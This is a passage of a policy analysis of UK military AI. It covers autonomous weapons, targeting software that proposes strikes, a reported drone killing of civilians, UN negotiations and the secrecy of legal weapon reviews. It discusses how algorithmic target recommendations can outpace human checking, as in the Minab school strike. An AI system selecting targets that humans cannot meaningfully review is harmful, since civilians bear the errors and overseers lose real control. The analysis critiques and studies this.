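| Loitering munition that picks its own targets | Probably not autonomous | Fully autonomous | Depends on whether the limits suit the place |
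| Software that proposes targets to an officer | Probably not autonomous | Partially autonomous at most | Not fully autonomous if the officer can really judge |

Under the government's definition, saying that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons means that all its weapons have appropriate human involvement. Nobody outside the ministry can check this claim without knowing what the ministry considers appropriate.

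### A ship, a city and a list of targets

The ministry's example is a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles. Near sea level, a missile at five times the speed of sound covers 30 kilometres in about 18 seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to confirm a target. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, notes that automatic air defences have been in use for over 20 years and cites an estimate that 89 countries have them. A ship's officers can decide when to switch the system to automatic and which directions it covers. The targets are distinctive and there are usually few civilians nearby, so limits set in advance give the officers real control. If the ship sails close to a busy airport, someone has to notice that the same settings may no longer be appropriate.

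The policy is much harder to apply to a loitering munition over a city. The government told the Lords that fighting at sea might justify more autonomy than would be appropriate in a "complex urban environment", but it did not say how much less would be appropriate in a city. If the streets are full of civilian traffic, the law may require an operator to confirm each target, because even software with a 5% false alarm rate could hit as many civilian vehicles as military ones. If most residents have left, a curfew is in force and surveillance shows only an occasional civilian car, two conscientious officers could apply the policy and disagree about whether parameters alone would be enough.

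An operator can confirm targets only while the link to the munition works. If jamming cuts the link, the munition must either abandon the attack or select a target without the operator. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes drones in Ukraine that increasingly choose their own targets when Russia jams them. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes this as reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. Somebody presumably launched the drone, though, and a government that wanted to show human involvement could point to the launch. The UK standard rules out that defence only if "appropriate" involvement means more than launching the weapon.

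Software that proposes hundreds of targets raises the opposite problem, because a human is in the loop every time. The 2022 standard may not apply if read literally, because it covers weapons that attack and this software only recommends targets. The ministry's ethical principles do apply, and under them the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes is essential.

Suppose the software proposes 300 targets an hour to ten officers, which gives each officer two minutes per target. If 5% of the proposals are wrong, the officers face 15 errors an hour, and if they catch two in three, they will still approve five wrong targets. A commander could slow the software down or assign more officers, but the policy sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on the number of proposals.

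In the war with Iran, a US strike hit a school in Minab. According to Cole and Wilkinson, an algorithm reportedly identified the target and human oversight failed to catch the error. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation which found that officials had reassessed and approved more than a thousand potential targets in days, when such work had once taken weeks or months. Palantir, whose software US forces used, replies that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, which may be true but is little evidence of how well they could do it.

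British forces are buying software for the same stage of targeting. Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code* reports that 26 companies have won places in an army scheme to develop AI for the "Decide" part of the target acquisition cycle. Chris Cole, the group's director, told Computer Weekly that speeding up these decisions "significantly erodes human oversight and accountability". The arithmetic supports him if the army uses the extra speed to strike more targets, but the software could improve officers' judgement if it gives them more time with each one.

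### Whether the standard needs a minimum

Critics made this complaint within days of the policy's publication. In Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*, British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign welcomed the recognition that there is a line machines should not cross, but thought the policy lacked detail and showed little leadership. (Article 36 is a campaign group named after the treaty provision.) Drone Wars UK calls the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". According to the think tank Agora, the United Nations Association – UK objects that the government has not said whether a weapon may ever identify people and fire on them automatically.

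The vagueness also causes a practical problem, because a start-up cannot build "context-appropriate" human involvement into a product if nobody will specify the context or what is appropriate to it. Sari therefore wants his proposed performance standards to cover human involvement.

The government replies that contexts differ too much for one rule. The purpose of the attack, the surroundings, the threat and the risk that the system will not behave as intended all affect what kind of human involvement would work best, and when. The Lords committee accepted much of this, acknowledging that setting a minimum for human involvement means weighing many factors, including the operator's training, how transparent the system is, and where and for how long forces use it.

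That is a good argument against a single minimum for all weapons. If someone had to approve every shot, the ship could not defend itself, but a rule loose enough for the ship would be reckless in the city. The argument is much weaker against separate minimums for particular settings. The ministry could, for instance, require live confirmation for any attack in a populated area, or forbid automatic attacks on people, without affecting missile defence. Even a few worked examples would help. When a peer asked in September 2022 whether officers would get operational guidance on acceptable weapons and practices, the ministry was still working out what "context-appropriate human involvement" meant in practice, according to the answer on Parallel Parliament. About seventeen months later, the government told the Lords that it was still researching the most effective ways to apply it.

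### Pressure on the policy in 2026

The 2022 policy still appears to be in force. The ministry's *Ambitious, safe, responsible* page showed no update or withdrawal in March 2026, and the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* treated the document as current at the end of May.

That article reported remarks Al Carns, the armed forces minister, made after a drone industry summit in Riga. He said there must always be a human in the loop, but that forces also need to be able to remove that person in some cases, because adversaries would not care about having one. He insisted this was consistent with existing policy.

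Carns was right about the policy's wording, which has never required a person to choose or approve each target. The Financial Times and Semafor nevertheless described the debate as being about relaxing such a requirement. Carns also said that some British missiles already "fly forward and identify targets and strike them", which is very close to the Lords committee's definition of a fully autonomous weapon.

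His reason fits the policy less well. The government lists the nature of the threat as one factor, so an enemy's speed could justify less supervision. But an enemy's lack of scruples does not make a British weapon better at recognising a civilian. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that removing humans from targeting decisions could put "significant pressure" on the legal rules about responsibility, foreseeability and civilian protection. International lawyers told the newspaper that no specific UK commitment explicitly bans doing so.

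Andy Burnham's government has since expanded its work on military AI, agreeing with Ukraine in August that British developers could train systems on Ukrainian battlefield data. Cole and Wilkinson want that investment to come with mandatory testing and more openness about how forces use AI.

In November the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on slides about the Digital Targeting Web, the programme to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons, that contained the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". By contrast, in 2022 the ministry called teams of humans and machines its "default approach" to AI. The phrase on the slides is not policy, and its significance depends largely on which tasks are autonomous by default. If it refers to moving data between sensors and headquarters, it is fairly innocuous. If it covers the choice of targets, the software would have to identify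 which cases need a person. It could flag cases where its confidence was low, but it would not flag a mistake made with high confidence, and nobody would see that mistake until after the strike.

In *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the charity Action on Armed Violence on 13 November, Overton (2026) raised concerns about human control and civilian casualties in Britain's targeting plans and criticised the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. That failure would undermine the last stage of the government's life-cycle account, because investigators cannot correct a system's errors if nobody records the civilians it harms.

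### The UK at the UN talks

The UK's reluctance to define autonomous weapons also shapes its diplomacy. In its 2024 submission to the UN, it argued that existing law has no gap on autonomy and that shared norms and standards would do more good than new binding rules. It wanted talks to stay within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so that countries likely to build these weapons would help write any rules. In 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles on preventing autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot comply with international humanitarian law. Such weapons are already illegal to use, so the articles would clarify the law more than extend it.

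Other states have pressed for a common standard of control, and 42 of them backed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The UK uses the same phrase but leaves each country a lot of room to decide what that control requires. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reported that delegations were still sharply divided when experts met in March 2026.

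On 21 November 2026 governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. It is unclear whether the UK argued in Geneva for anything beyond its 2024 position. The outcome does not contradict that position, because the text could still set non-binding norms. But the drafters will have to state which weapons the rules cover, which the UK declined to do in 2024, even for its own purposes.

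## What is public about the reviews, and the dispute over it

In Geneva the UK argued that existing law covers autonomous weapons. The ministry applies that law to a particular weapon by reviewing it before anyone uses it, so the UK's argument depends heavily on how good the reviews are. People outside the ministry have very little evidence about their quality.

### What the UK publishes

A government could disclose four things about its reviews:

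- the procedure: who reviews weapons, at what stage and against which rules
- the fact that its lawyers have reviewed a particular system, with the date
- the conclusion, including any limits on how forces may use the system
- the reasoning, together with the test data behind it

The UK Ministry of Defence publishes the procedure, in the guidance of March 2016. It does not routinely publish the rest. In place of a list of reviewed systems, ministers have offered a general assurance. Nick Harvey, armed forces minister from 2010 to 2012, told Parliament that all weapons and equipment entering service since 1999 had gone through a formal legal review. The campaign group Article 36 quotes his answer in *UK reviews of weapons under Article 36*. Harvey gave one figure, but it was for weapons outside the process: more than 1,800 weapons and systems in the inventory had entered service before the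 duty took effect. (He dated the duty to 1999. The UK ratified the Protocol in January 1998 and the treaty binds a new party after six months, so his assurance may not cover a few months' worth of purchases.)

The public record on AI-enabled systems is patchy. When a Lords committee asked about reviews of AI-enabled weapons, the government answered without naming any system its lawyers had reviewed. The notice to industry for Project NYX does not mention a review. Drone Wars UK, which compiled a list of 26 military AI programmes, reports that the ministry refused to give it or the national press any details of three RAF programmes called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the programmes need a review.

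The UK is more open than most countries about its review procedure. In 2016 the campaign group Article 36 counted fewer than thirty states known to review weapons, and only six had outlined their procedures at the international talks on autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense described its process in a written response to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), citing the standing instructions that its services issue to their staff. These include an air force instruction of July 2011 that covers cyber capabilities by name. Unlike these instructions, which direct officials, the British guidance mainly describes the process to outsiders.

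The Dutch authorities have also disclosed that very few of their approvals come without conditions. The British guidance contains nothing comparable. But neither the Dutch nor the American disclosures would let an outsider check an individual review.

### The depleted-uranium review that never happened

Armies use depleted uranium, a dense metal left over from uranium enrichment, in armour-piercing ammunition. Campaigners have long worried about its health effects on people living where forces have fired it. Harvey told MPs that a ministry review had found the UK's depleted-uranium munitions permissible under the Geneva Conventions on humanitarian and environmental grounds.

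It then emerged that the review had never taken place. Harvey apologised for misleading MPs, said he had made the error "in good faith", and ordered civil servants to review the weapons' legality. That review had not yet taken place when Article 36 wrote its account, which it based on a report in the Guardian.

The lack of a review did not necessarily breach the treaty. If the munitions were among the 1,800 older weapons and systems, the UK had no duty to review them, although McClelland had thought it prudent to review old weapons that had become controversial. The mistake was that a minister described the findings of a legal review that nobody had carried out, evidently without anyone looking for the document first. A public list of completed reviews, with dates, would have exposed it immediately.

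Article 36 also cites the older case of cluster munitions. For years the UK maintained that it had "carefully weighed" their military usefulness against the risk to civilians. According to Article 36, citing the report *Out of Balance* by the campaign group Landmine Action, officials had made no effort to find out what the risk was. An outsider would have needed to see the reasoning, not just a list, to discover this failure.

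### Nuclear warheads

On 27 February 2020 Peter Burt asked the ministry whether it had reviewed the Trident nuclear warhead and its Mark 4A modification, and if so when. The Ministry of Defence (2020) treated this as a freedom of information request and replied on 13 March that it had conducted no Article 36 reviews for any of the UK's nuclear warheads.

The ministry gave a legal reason. When the UK ratified the Protocol in 1998, it recorded its understanding that the rules the Protocol introduced apply only to conventional weapons. Article 36 is one of those rules, so in the UK's view it creates no duty to review a nuclear warhead. The conference that negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 did not discuss the legality of nuclear weapons, and the ICRC had said when it submitted the draft that it did not intend to raise the subject.

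That explains why the ministry did not look into the question, but it does not mean the warheads are lawful. The UK's reservation expressly leaves other rules of international law untouched, and the use of a nuclear weapon would still have to comply with them. The reasoning does not apply to autonomous systems, which are conventional weapons unless they carry a nuclear warhead.

The reply is also relevant to secrecy, because the ministry took about two weeks to say whether a review existed for some of its most closely guarded weapons. But confirming that a whole class of weapons is exempt reveals less than giving review dates for a new drone would.

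### The Lords committee asks for proof

In December 2023 the Lords committee on AI in weapon systems called on the government to show Parliament that it had an effective system for reviewing AI-enabled autonomous weapons. The committee was particularly concerned about weapons that keep learning after deployment. It also wanted thresholds that would trigger a new review. One threshold might be a rise of one percentage point in the rate at which software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

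The UK Government answered in three paragraphs in February 2024. It said a review establishes whether a weapon can function properly for its designed purpose and whether international law would prohibit its use. Article 36 does not include the first question, though it is a sensible one to ask about software. The government said developers should expect repeated reviews, and that a new one "would be appropriate" after an update that materially changed the weapon. It accepted that learning systems pose particular challenges and that its procedures would have to adapt, and said it was working on this with experts and other countries. To show that it had been open, it cited the evidence and private briefings it had given the committee.

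This does not meet the demand. The government did not give a threshold for how large a change must be to count as material, and it could report only work in progress on weapons that learn. The committee's members had received the private briefings as part of their inquiry and were evidently still not convinced that the system was effective.

The government had some reason not to publish figures, because no single number would suit every weapon and some numbers would reveal how well a weapon performs. But it could still have listed the kinds of change that require a new legal review.

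### The argument from secrecy

Critics have a broader argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The UK holds that existing law is enough to deal with autonomous weapons.
2. Existing law is enough only if reviews reliably catch weapons that forces could not use lawfully.
3. Nobody outside the ministry can check whether they do.

If all three are true, the public has to take the UK's position on trust.

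The government accepts the first premise, since it told the Lords that international humanitarian law is an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework". It would dispute the second, because it regards reviews as one safeguard among several. A good commander can sometimes make up for a weak review, but that is less likely with a weapon that picks its own targets after the commander has given orders. The other safeguards are also mostly internal to the ministry and the forces, so relying on them does not make the system any easier to check. On the third premise, SIPRI (2015) called reviews "national procedures beyond any kind of international oversight", and that description still fits the UK.

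Article 36 drew a stronger conclusion in *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, its April 2016 briefing for diplomats in Geneva. It argued that national reviews cannot deal with autonomous weapons and that states need to agree international rules. Only the states that want such a weapon would review it, and everyone else would live with the consequences without a say. Review teams are small and mostly made up of lawyers, who may not understand a complex technical system. States also apply different law. Some consider human rights and others do not, so a weapon could pass in one country and fail in another.

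The group's deeper worry is that reviewers look at one weapon at a time, so no single review would consider the general transfer of decisions about force from people to machines. It also worries that each approval could become a precedent for the next. It pointed out, too, that reviewers have no agreed standard of human control to apply. This is its hardest point to answer, because a lawyer cannot test a drone against a rule that states have not written, and the UK's own phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", does not supply one.

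Secrecy alone is a weaker argument for a treaty, because unless the treaty provided for inspections, each state would presumably still decide in private whether its weapons complied. Article 36 also writes that there is a lack of evidence that reviews have stopped states from adopting problematic weapons. This is true, but a review that led a project team to change or drop a design would normally leave no public record, so the lack of evidence proves little either way.

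### Reasons for keeping reviews secret

The best reason for secrecy is to protect performance data. Suppose a review finds that a loitering munition recognises vehicles poorly at dusk and abandons its attack if jamming cuts the link. An enemy who read that would move at dusk and buy more jammers. This justifies withholding test results and some of the limits on use, but not the date of a review when the ministry has already announced the weapon, its price and its makers.

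British reviews are also legal advice, which governments normally keep confidential so that lawyers can be frank. But the ministry, as the client, can waive that confidentiality. It could also publish a conclusion without releasing the advice, much as the government published a summary of its legal position on air strikes in Syria in April 2018. Under the Freedom of Information Act, officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure before withholding information under the exemptions for defence or legal advice.

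Within the ministry, a second lawyer must approve and sign each review. This should catch errors of law, but it is less likely to catch a flaw in the tests, because both lawyers belong to the same small branch and depend on what the project team gives them.

Closed briefings let parliamentarians hear about classified systems, but members would need technical and legal help to question what they hear. The Lords committee accepted that some material is too sensitive to publish, but said secrecy "must not be used to sidestep accountability". The UK Government promised to share "suitable information" about classified programmes with Parliament, which leaves the ministry to judge what is suitable.

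### How independent are the lawyers?

The reviewing lawyers work for the organisation that wants to buy the weapon. They are serving officers on short postings, and they may later depend on senior colleagues for promotion. The published guidance does not mention the lawyers having a veto.

The reviewers, however, are qualified lawyers who answer to a professional regulator as well as to the ministry, and in 2016 no single service commanded their branch. They also know how forces fight, can see classified material, and can talk to a project team while a design is still easy to change, advantages that an outside body would struggle to match. Nothing in the public record shows that anyone has pressed them to approve a weapon, but the secrecy of the reviews would hide any such pressure.

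Moving the reviews out of the ministry could therefore do more harm than good. It would be better to leave the lawyers where they are and let a security-cleared outsider read a sample of their finished reviews, with the test data, and report to Parliament on their quality. Article 36 has suggested something similar, drawing on work with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic on how the UK and EU regulate medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and police weapons. Its suggestions included independent bodies to enforce compliance and clear political responsibility for a review's outcome. In 2024 the government was considering whether an independent group of experts could examine sensitive defence uses of AI, though its concern was ethics, not weapon reviews.

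### The ethics panel and its successor

That idea came from a review of the AI Ethics Advisory Panel. The panel never conducted weapon reviews, though people sometimes think it checked individual weapons. The Ministry of Defence set it up in 2021 to advise on principles, policies and frameworks for AI, and says it had no power to make decisions. Its members came from universities, industry and civil society as well as defence. At its September 2023 meeting, it looked at how three research projects had tried to apply the ministry's ethical principles, which was probably the closest it came to examining particular systems.

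The AI Ethics Advisory Panel's eleventh meeting, on 3 December 2025, appears to have been its last. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) list Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, among the attendees, with an engineer from BAE Systems and several academics. Officials wanted advice on updating the 2022 policy. Members suggested paying attention to the ethical risks of *not* using AI and giving people real ways to disagree with a machine's output. A concern directly relevant to weapon reviews was that human oversight could become secondary if legal and ethical checks increasingly run through systems designed around machine requirements.

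The panel had not met since February. Its members asked to meet more often, and officials agreed to draw up a schedule. By autumn 2026, Drone Wars UK was reporting that the ministry had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, adding, "Experts apparently being preferred to ethics." The new name is weak evidence of such a preference, since the old panel also consisted of experts. It matters more whether the group includes critics such as Moyes and publishes its minutes, but Drone Wars UK gives no details of its membership or remit.

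### What the ministry could disclose

The ministry can change its position on secrecy, as it did with the panel's papers. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* reported in August 2023 that the ministry was refusing to publish the panel's minutes, its terms of membership and the reports prepared for it, although independent members had repeatedly asked for openness. The group obtained some of the papers through a freedom of information request and published them. Six months later the government promised to release the minutes, and has since done so. Those papers concerned policy, though, and a weapon review contains far more that an enemy could use.

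A modest form of partial disclosure still looks workable. Each year the ministry could publish the number of reviews it completed, how many covered AI-enabled systems, how many led to limits on use, how many were repeat reviews after an update, and how often its lawyers decided that an item needed no review. If it reviewed only four AI-enabled systems in a year and rejected one, observers might guess which, so it could combine several years' figures. It could also publish the date of the latest review for programmes it has already announced, while including secret programmes only in the totals.

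These figures would let Parliament answer some simple questions that it cannot answer now. According to Drone Wars UK, ministers have exempted the new taskforce for speeding up military AI, which has £100 million to spend, from "standard financial and procedural controls". Ministers have no power to exempt it from Article 36, and a published list of review dates would show whether lawyers had reviewed the weapons it helps to buy first. The figures would not show whether the reviews were any good, so someone with a security clearance would still need to read a sample.
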